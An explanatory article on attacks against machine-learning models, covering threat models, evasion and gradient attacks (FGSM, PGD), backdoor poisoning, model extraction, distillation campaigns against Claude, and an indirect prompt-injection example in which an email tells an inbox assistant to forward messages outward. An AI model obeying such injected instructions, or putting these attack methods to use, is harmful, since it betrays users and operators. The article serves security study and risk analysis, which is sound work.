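# How an attacker's knowledge and goal affect the severity of attacks on machine-learning models

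## What is an adversarial attack, and what makes one severe?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail, leak information or serve a purpose its operator forbids. By 2004 researchers were already fooling the simple classifiers inside spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks, the layered models behind most of today's AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, reports more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. Much of this work measures how often an attack succeeds. It provides less evidence about how much damage follows, or whether that damage depends more on the attacker's knowledge of the model or on the attacker's goal.

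A trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input X, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output Y, such as a probability for each label it can assign. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) writes this as F: X → Y. Training determines the function by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that weight its internal connections, until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. This does not guarantee sensible outputs for other inputs.

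Papernot and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network trained to compute a logical AND. It takes two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its output should be 1 only when both inputs round up to 1. Across all possible pairs of inputs, the output is low in one region and high in another, with a slope between them. Near the bottom of the slope, a small change to the input is enough to make the output high. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and an attacker can change many of them at once.

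### Four families of attack

Evasion attacks change the input and leave the model alone. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the notation of Papernot and colleagues, the attacker wants the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong output Y*:

$$\arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(X + \delta) = Y^*$$

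The double bars stand for some measure of size, such as the number of pixels changed. Researchers have evaded road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Ordinary evaders tend to use less mathematics. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that used face recognition to check identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the system and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits. Some people wore masks, and others held up pictures of somebody else.

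Poisoning attacks come earlier, while the model is learning. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which learned from incoming mail, so that later malicious messages would get through. In the same year, Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, after less than 24 hours. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and gives them all the same false label. The finished model then assigns that label whenever the mark appears, but otherwise shows little sign of anything wrong. The mark can be a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that researchers have used as triggers against face recognition.

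Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is already a breach if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. In model extraction, the attacker steals the model itself or builds a working imitation of it.

Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which instructions hidden in material that the model reads are intended to change what it does. It works because these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. For example, if an assistant has access to someone's inbox, an attacker can send an email that tells the assistant to forward certain messages to an outside address. The owner of the inbox doesn't have to type anything. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish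 it from attacks by the user, which include jailbreaks, where a user tries to get around the developer's restrictions on the model's answers.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

These families describe where an attack enters a system, but not who is behind it. To describe the attacker, security researchers write down a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that scientific work on defences requires a threat model. Without one, they say, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker under no constraints could tamper with the model's parameters. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still uses almost the same three-part description.

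An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model fully, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between.

Capability is what the attacker can do, as distinct from what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy includes control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to send queries. Researchers who study evasion usually add a limit on the size of the change to the input. Carlini and colleagues write this limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is a small number. On images, it often means that no single pixel may change by more than ε. Such a limit makes little sense for malicious software,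 because the attacker can rewrite any amount of the program as long as it still does its damage.

An attacker's knowledge is distinct from their capability, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who downloads a freely available model knows everything about it but cannot alter the copy running in a stranger's car.

The goal is the hardest of the three to define, because the word has at least two technical senses. Carlini and colleagues use it for the kind of mistake the attacker is trying to cause. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Sometimes only one kind of mistake is useful to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and may have no interest in the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the property of the system that the attack violates, which can be availability,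 integrity or privacy, with misuse as a fourth category for models that generate text or images. In ordinary use, a goal is what the attacker ultimately wants. The people who held photographs up to ID.me's cameras wanted money, and they hoped to get it by violating the classifier's integrity. The harm an attack does probably depends more on the goal in this ordinary sense than in either technical one.

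### The grid of 2015

Papernot and colleagues made an early attempt to lay these factors out together. They set four goals along one axis and five levels of knowledge along the other. The goals, applied to a stop sign, look like this:

- Confidence reduction: the classifier still outputs "stop", with a lower probability.
- Misclassification: it outputs anything other than "stop".
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces some input, of whatever origin, that the classifier labels "speed limit". The input can be visual noise that no person would recognise.
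- Source/target misclassification: the attacker must start from this stop sign and get "speed limit".

The levels of knowledge run from the strongest attacker to the weakest.

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The training data, the training method and the complete network, including its parameter values |
| Architecture | The complete network with its parameter values, without the training data |
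| Training data | A substitute dataset from the same distribution as the original, without the network's design |
| Oracle | The chance to submit inputs, see the outputs and choose the next input accordingly |
| Samples | A stock of input–output pairs, with no say over the inputs |

The "oracle" row describes access more than knowledge, and Papernot and colleagues label the whole axis "capabilities". They call the ordering loose. The attack gets harder as the attacker gets weaker.

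The paper's own attack belongs in the "architecture" row, under source/target misclassification, the most demanding of the four goals. It made a network that recognises handwritten digits misread any digit as any other with 97.10% success, while altering 4.02% of the input features on average. This is a very strong result, but it harmed nobody because the digits came from MNIST, a standard research dataset. If the same attack worked against software that reads the amounts on cheques, it would occupy the same cell of the grid but might cost somebody a lot of money.

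Papernot and colleagues designed the grid to rank attacks by difficulty, not harm. They also limited it to attacks on a trained classifier's accuracy, so it leaves out poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection. A reader who treats difficulty as a measure of danger will overestimate some hard attacks and underestimate some easy ones. Even confidence reduction, which seems the weakest goal in the grid, can cause harm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. An attacker could overload those analysts just by lowering the detector's confidence.

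### Two meanings of "severe"

Researchers and journalists call an attack severe when it rarely fails or when it does great harm. To risk analysts, severity means how much harm an attack does if it succeeds, and feasibility means how likely it is to succeed, given the time, skill, knowledge and access it needs. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, is evidence about feasibility but does not measure harm.

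*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models or objectives. A backdoor that makes a robot do what the attacker wants and a printed patch that makes it worse at its job could both score 90%, but the two figures would measure different risks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) covers models that predict how their surroundings will change, which a machine can use for planning. It asks researchers to report how far along the causal chain they have shown an attack to reach, from a change inside the model, through the predicted future, the plan and the action, to a real consequence for safety. Most published numbers would fall near the start of that chain. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) similarly criticizes the standard tools for testing attacks because they examine a model in isolation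 from the system around it.

Risk combines feasibility and severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the agency is now revising, defines it as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST's older *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers computer security in general, splits the probability into how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack, once started, is to do harm. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by the American research institute RAND, similarly separates the threat, meaning the probability that an attack occurs, from the target's vulnerability and from the consequences. A hotel and a fortified military base might face the same probability of a car bomb, but the bomb is more likely to do serious damage at the hotel.

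Carried over to machine learning, with knowledge and goal written in, this gives a working formula for one attacker with one goal:

**expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given knowledge and goal) × average harm (given success, goal and deployment)**

The middle factor is feasibility, which also includes the attacker's capabilities. The last factor, severity, is an average over the possible consequences of a successful attack, including the many cases where there are none. An attack succeeds if the model produces the output the attacker wanted, so a misread sign counts as a success whether or not anyone gets hurt.

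The road sign shows how much the last factor can matter. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign and a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, one picture ends up in the wrong album. If the classifier drives a warning display on a dashboard, the driver sees the wrong symbol, but she can also see the sign, so the mistake causes harm only if she trusts the display over her own eyes. A self-driving car might fail to brake, depending on what else it relies on and who is crossing.

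The success rates may differ as well. If the stickers fool the photo app nine times in ten but fool the car, which sees the sign from changing distances and angles, only one time in twenty (both figures are invented), the attack is eighteen times as likely to succeed against the app. The expected harm per attempt is still greater for the car if a sign misread by the car does, on average, more than eighteen times as much damage as a misfiled photograph, which seems very likely.

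That comparison holds the first factor constant, but in practice it varies. Nobody gains much by misfiling a stranger's photographs, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, a common example in papers on evasion. Attackers also respond to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may wait, spend more, change methods or pick an easier target. Keeping a model's parameters secret may therefore make attacks less likely to succeed, so that fewer people try, or it may lead attackers to find another way in. Multiplying the factors is still valid because each is conditional on the ones before it, but a calculation that changes one factor cannot assume that the others will stay the same.

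The formula doesn't settle whether knowledge or the goal matters more, even though knowledge enters it directly in one place and the goal in two. If the chance of success collapses when an attacker can't see the model's internals, knowledge could outweigh everything else. If it barely drops, most of the variation in harm must come from other factors. Knowing more may also let an attacker pursue goals that would otherwise be out of reach, in which case part of the goal's apparent effect is due to knowledge.

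## What can an attacker know about a model, and how do they find it out?

Most papers describe an attacker's knowledge simply as white-box, gray-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model, its training data and its hyperparameters, which are the settings the developer chose before training. Their black-box attacker may be able to query the model but otherwise knows nothing about how the developer trained it. A gray-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

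Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how well a system withstands the worst possible attacker. The definition of a white-box attack therefore includes adaptive attacks, whose designers know what defence they face. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because these attacks require only the interface that ordinary users have.

Under a literal reading of these definitions, someone who downloads a model with published parameters but undisclosed training data is a gray-box attacker. Most researchers would call that person a white-box attacker, because the parameters are enough to work out how the model's output responds to any change in its input. Vassilev and colleagues also use this looser sense when they discuss white-box membership inference. The strict definition would hardly work there, because an attacker who already had the training data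 would have no membership to infer.

Researchers use "black-box" even more loosely. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) surveyed what attackers in published papers actually know. One of their examples is projected gradient descent, a standard evasion attack. The researchers who proposed it tested it with three attackers that they called black-box. All three had the target's training data and the developer's original training procedure. Two also knew the exact architecture and could see the model's scores. None of the three is a black-box attacker by NIST's definition.

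### The four dimensions of FAIL

Real systems tend to be partly secret and partly public. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, while its training data come from customers' computers and stay private. Its features are the properties of a program that it takes as input. Some are easy to guess, such as the requests the program makes to the operating system, but the company keeps others secret, such as a reputation score. Calling an attacker who faces this detector "gray-box" is accurate, but it doesn't specify which of these things the attacker knows.

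Suciu and colleagues replace the boxes with four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL.

| Dimension | What it records | Questions for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which input features the attacker can read | Which features could the developer keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithm | Which learning algorithm the attacker can use to imitate the target | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm? The parameters? |
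| Instances | Which labelled training examples the attacker has | Are there enough of them to train a good classifier? |
| Leverage | Which features the attacker can change | What side effects do the changes have? |

The first three matter because an attacker without the real model usually builds a substitute, called a surrogate model, and tests the attack on that. If the attacker doesn't know some of the features, the surrogate only approximates the target. If they don't know the algorithm, they have to pick another and hope the attack also works on the target. If they lack training examples, the surrogate may have weaknesses that the target doesn't share. An attack that exploits those weaknesses works on the surrogate but fails on the target, so the attacker overestimates their chances.

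Leverage is an attacker's ability to change a model's features, which is separate from knowing what those features are. If a model predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using tweets and several public databases of vulnerabilities, an attacker could know every feature and still be able to change only the ones that come from tweets. Posting tweets to change the word counts also changes the number of tweets, and the features the attacker can't change may cancel out the effect. Conversely, a malware author might be able to rewrite the whole program without knowing which parts the detector examines.

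The four dimensions also show where earlier experiments were unrealistic. Researchers often tested whether an attack still worked when the attacker used a different algorithm than the target model, but security companies often rely on secret features. Suciu and colleagues found that one existing evasion attack was less effective when they limited the attacker's knowledge along more of these dimensions.

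FAIL is less useful for describing attackers who learn about a model by querying it. It treats the number of queries as a constraint on the attack, alongside its four dimensions, but doesn't separately account for what each answer contains. This was reasonable for malware detectors in 2018, but it is less suitable for a model that anyone can query over the internet.

### Who knows more than whom

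Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training and the defence. Within each category they ask when one attacker knows strictly more than another. They represent each source of information as an oracle, O, which takes an input *a* and returns some information. In the simplest case, oracle O₁ dominates O₂ if the attacker can compute everything O₂ returns from what O₁ returns:

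$$O_2 \sqsubset O_1 \quad \text{if some efficient } f \text{ satisfies } f(O_1(a)) = O_2(a) \text{ for every input } a$$

Three common kinds of access to a model then fall into line:

$$\text{labels} \sqsubset \text{scores} \sqsubset \text{parameters}$$

Suppose the input is a photograph of a stop sign. An attacker with the parameters can run the model to get its scores, say 0.7 for "stop", 0.2 for "yield" and 0.1 for "speed limit". An attacker with only the scores can pick the largest to get the label, "stop". The label does not reveal the scores, since "stop" could have scored 0.7 or 0.99, and three scores for one photograph do not determine millions of parameters. An attacker who alters the photograph slightly and sees the score for "stop" drop from 0.7 to 0.65 knows that they are making progress, whereas an attacker with only labels would see "stop" both times.

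An attacker who knows a model's exact architecture is better informed than one who only has a list of possible architectures that includes it. But some attackers can't be ranked this way. One might know the architecture and have no access to the running model, while another can query the model but knows nothing about its design, and neither can work out what the other knows. Mathematicians call a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared a partial order.

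The other categories work similarly. For data, Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish the actual training set, fresh examples from the same distribution, and unrelated examples. An attacker may have any combination of these, and one combination outranks another only if it is larger. For training, knowing the complete procedure outranks knowing a single fact about it, such as the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). For the defence, the best-informed attacker knows the method and its settings, a weaker one knows only the method, and a still weaker one has only a list of possible methods.

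This makes it hard to plot "knowledge" along a single axis, as Papernot and colleagues did in their grid. An attacker who has only the parameters can't be ranked against one who has the training data and the training procedure but has never had access to the model. The ordering also doesn't measure how much more useful one kind of knowledge is than another. It ranks scores above labels, for example, but only experiments can show whether the difference is trivial or decisive. And it compares oracles one answer at a time, so an attacker with a million label queries may well learn more than one with ten score queries, even though scores rank above labels.

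Fenaux and Kerschbaum applied their categories to recent attacks on image classifiers. They gathered 83 papers and found none in which the attacker used information about the defence. They also found that most of the transfer attacks they studied, which work on a surrogate and never query the target, used the target's training procedure to build the surrogate. The papers did not state this assumption. So a published success rate for an attacker with "no access" to the model may depend on the attacker knowing how the model was trained.

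### What a service gives away

An attacker's knowledge of a hidden model also depends on how much the service around it reveals. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, separate model knowledge, which covers the parameters, architecture and training data, from interface disclosure, which covers whatever the deployed system returns. Papers use "black-box" for services that return only a label, add an explanation of each decision, or return a full gradient, even though these interfaces differ greatly in what they reveal.

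A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each part of the input, how fast the output would change if that part changed slightly. Developers sometimes use gradients to explain a decision, because a large number marks an input that mattered. The simplest model shows why this is risky. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad \nabla_x f(x) = w$$

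The gradient on the right is the complete list of weights, so a service that hides its parameters but returns gradients as explanations reveals every weight in one query. An attacker can then calculate the only remaining parameter, the constant b, from one score.

Larger models take more queries to copy. Oksuz and colleagues review an analysis by Milli and colleagues of a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units. Under certain assumptions about the units, an attacker can recover the network with a number of gradient queries that grows like h log h. With label queries, the number grows at least as fast as d times h. The number of gradient queries doesn't depend on d because each gradient contains one number per input. Milli and colleagues also trained copies of a network that recognises the handwritten digits in MNIST. They reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared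 with 1,000 label queries. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain 7,840 numbers, which partly explains the advantage.

Members of the public are more likely to receive a counterfactual explanation than a gradient. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case with a different outcome, such as that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. This helps the applicant, but an attacker can also use it to work out roughly where the boundary between "approve" and "refuse" lies. In one reviewed study, on the Adult dataset of census records, an attacker used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. The attacker also knew how each feature was distributed in the population.

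Explanations do not always help an attacker. One method that worked on simple models of tabular data did not work with pixel-level explanations of images. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies introduce a better attack algorithm along with the explanation, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the results. A fair comparison would use the same attacker and the same number of queries, with and without the explanation.

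Turning explanations off is only a partial remedy. An attacker can train a surrogate on the model's ordinary answers and generate explanations from the surrogate. Someone else's explanation report may also leak, or its owner may share it.

### Published, leaked and stolen weights

The easiest way to learn a model's parameters is to download them. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the parameters, also called weights, so that other people can run and modify the models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed models. Anyone with an internet connection can therefore get all the parameters of a highly capable model, although running the largest models takes expensive hardware. Developers usually don't publish the training data, which is why NIST's term for attackers who have the parameters but not the data differs from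 common usage.

An attacker can also learn about a closed model from papers and manuals, which may name its architecture, the sources of its training data or the features it uses. Sometimes the data are public, as with the predictor of software exploits, so an attacker can collect much the same training set as the developer.

If the documentation doesn't name the model behind a service, an attacker may be able to identify it by fingerprinting. They send the service a set of test inputs and compare its answers with those of models they already know. If it matches an unmodified open-weight model, the attacker goes from the lowest level of knowledge to the highest, because they can download the parameters. But many developers adapt open-weight models before using them, in which case the public weights only approximate those of the deployed model.

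A service's name can mislead customers and attackers about which model answers their requests, so an attacker may prepare by studying the wrong model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI silently forwarded requests for its Kimi model to Anthropic's model, Claude, and presented Claude's responses as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days.

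Closed weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. An attacker might also steal weights by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to ordinary cybersecurity, so their taxonomy barely covers what may be the most direct way to gain white-box knowledge of a closed model.

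An attacker can learn about a model through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that a device gives off while running them. For larger image-recognition networks, another team used Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that it disturbs the neighbouring rows. Both methods require the attacker to be near the hardware or to run code on it, so they are less of a threat to a model in a well-guarded data centre than to one inside a device that the attacker can buy.

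### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction needs no such proximity. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first attacks of this kind to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied several types of model from online prediction services. Their method for logistic regression, a simple and common classifier, is little more than school algebra. The classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

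$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chooses x and the service returns p, so each query supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant b. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, and 21 suitable queries determine all of them. If the service returns only a label, the attacker cannot form these equations and must search for the boundary between the two labels, which takes many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding the probabilities did not make a model safe from copying.

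Neural networks are harder to extract, and Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible. One reason is that swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart by querying the model. An attacker would normally settle for a model that behaves identically, but extracting even that is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. Such results concern the worst case, so they don't protect any particular network. They also don't rule out partial or approximate copies.

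*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by a team led by Nicholas Carlini, describes how to extract one of a commercial model's many layers through its normal interface. That layer, the last, is a matrix that turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The internal list is much shorter than the list of tokens, so the scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the internal list has entries. An attacker who collects enough answers can work out that number. For less than $20 at normal prices, the team recovered the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a transformation that the answers cannot determine. They also found the length of the internal list in the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, a figure OpenAI had not published, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost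 less than $2,000.

Most people who copy language models want a model with the same abilities, not the original's parameters. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Outsiders who do it covertly often have only the teacher's outputs. The quality of their copy depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers.

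Attackers can collect a great many exchanges with a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had announced in February. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

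The US government made similar accusations in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies accused six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

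Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on advanced chips, which it says distillation undermines. But it is well placed to count the requests that reach its own servers. It is harder to establish how much the copies gained. Anthropic attributes the laboratories' rapid progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges alone cannot confirm that. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments, in which it found that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

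In many of the campaigns, attackers sought Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. This reasoning resembles the explanations that Oksuz and colleagues study, because it gives someone training a student model far more information than the answer alone. Anthropic has since reduced this interface disclosure by having Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Honest users therefore also see less of how the model reached its answer.

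### Learning during the attack

Querying a model is a capability, but every answer adds to the attacker's knowledge, so a label such as "black-box" may describe only the start of an attack. One laboratory in Anthropic's account sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the ones that had worked. The laboratory had started with little information about the defence, in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's sense, and gained some by trial and error.

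Attackers can also learn from each other. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sends many queries in search of one adversarial example and would normally throw away the rest of the answers. Those answers are valuable to someone trying to copy the model. The two could share the cost of the queries, or one could sell the data to the other. The paper presents this as a possibility that researchers have neglected, but something close to it is already happening with language models. Some of the services that resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it also record the conversations and sell them, so a buyer can learn from the model without querying it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from outside vendors and used them for distillation.

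An attacker may use what one attack reveals to carry out another. Duddu and colleagues give several examples. In one, an attacker might infer the overall make-up of the training data, use that to train a better surrogate, and then use the surrogate for membership inference. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as often "a step toward other attacks", since an attacker who has the architecture and weights can then use white-box methods. A company that distils a competitor's model, however, may want only the copy.

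An attacker's knowledge of a model can also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. When a developer replaces a model, attackers keep what they have learned but may have to check how much of it still applies.

This complicates the middle factor of the formula for expected harm, the chance of success given the attacker's knowledge. A threat model that lists only what the attacker knows at the start will understate the threat from anyone with time, money and access to the service. It should also state what the attacker could find out before being stopped, and what resources that would take. For example, an attacker can recover a logistic regression with 20 features in 21 queries if it returns its probabilities.

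## What does full knowledge of the model give an attacker?

The gradient is usually the most useful thing an attacker can calculate from a model's parameters. It contains one number for each part of the input, such as a pixel in an image. Brightening a pixel raises the output if its number is positive and lowers the output if it is negative. An attacker without the parameters can make the same changes to the pixels, but has to guess which ones will help or find out some other way.

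### A hundred small changes

A simple linear classifier shows how much worse guessing is than knowing the model. Suppose a malware detector uses 100 features of a file. It multiplies each one by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and flags the file as malicious if the total is above zero. A malware author's file scores 0.5, and the author can change each feature by at most 0.1.

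The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so an attacker who has the parameters knows the sign of every weight. They lower each feature that has a positive weight and raise each feature that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 off the score, so the hundred changes lower it from 0.5 to −0.5 and the file passes as harmless.

An author who doesn't know the signs might flip a coin to decide which way to change each feature. About half of the changes then lower the score by 0.01 each and the other half raise it by the same amount, so they mostly cancel out. The score typically moves by about 0.1, in either direction. To get the score below zero, the author would have to guess at least 76 of the 100 signs correctly, which has about a one in 11 million chance.

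The same reasoning works for any number of features n, if every weight has the same size m and the attacker may change each feature by ε. With the signs, the attacker moves the score by εm for every feature, or εmn in total. With random signs, the changes are independent, so their variances add up to n(εm)². The typical movement is the square root of that:

$$\frac{\text{known signs}}{\text{random signs}} = \frac{\varepsilon m n}{\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

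The advantage therefore grows with the size of the input. It is a factor of 10 for 100 features, 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and about 388 for the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. This helps explain how changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

Real weights differ in size, which makes the advantage of full knowledge smaller. If only one feature matters, an attacker who guesses its sign has a 50% chance of doing as well as one who knows it. The attacker also doesn't need perfect knowledge. In the malware example, getting 80 of the 100 signs right lowers the score by 0.6, which is still enough for the attack to succeed.

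### From one step to many

The gradient of a neural network is different for every input, so an attacker has to calculate it for each image. They can do this with backpropagation, which developers use in training to calculate how the loss, the measure of the model's error, depends on the parameters. Developers then change the parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker calculates how the loss depends on the input and changes the input to increase it.

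Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the loss for the label they want and moves each pixel in the direction that reduces it.

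The method raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Each pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise of the same size. It still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

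*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this, having found that networks were less linear in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. The attack still works because an output can bend many times along the way and end up far from where it started. The √n rule is exact for a linear model with equal-sized weights, but it is only a rough guide for a neural network.

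If the output bends, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to what happens further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a defence:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

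- xᵗ is the altered image after t steps. The attack often starts from a random point near the original.
- The gradient, ∇ₓL, is the one at xᵗ, so the direction can change from step to step.
- α is the size of each step.
- S is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that move no pixel by more than ε.
- Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit.

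On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, in steps of 2. A value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If a step takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

The attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2015 used the parameters differently. It limited how many pixels could change but not by how much. It calculated how changing each pixel would affect each of the network's ten outputs, one per digit. It used these calculations to build a "saliency map" and pick the two pixels that would do most to raise the target digit's output while lowering the others. It set both to full brightness and repeated the process until the network gave the wrong answer or 14.5% of the pixels had changed.

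The attack succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. When the attack darkened pixels instead of brightening them, its success rate fell to 64.7%, although the attacker knew just as much about the model. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the network was small and had no defence.

### Where the search fails

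An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the effect of any change to the input, but still has to find a change that works. There are far too many combinations of pixel values to try them all. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches by repeatedly adjusting the input in a direction that increases the loss. It may stop where no small change increases the loss further, even if a much higher loss is possible within the permitted limits. This kind of problem is called non-convex, and no known method solves every non-convex problem efficiently.

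Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that a few isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Robustness measured with PGD has held up better for some defences than for others. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) kept PGD but chose its starting directions more carefully. For three defences, this lowered the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point or less. For a fourth, Feature Scatter, accuracy fell from 52.98% to 38.08%, so much of its apparent strength came from PGD's poorly chosen starting directions.

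Researchers now often use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, instead of PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares the two on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For eleven of these classifiers, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

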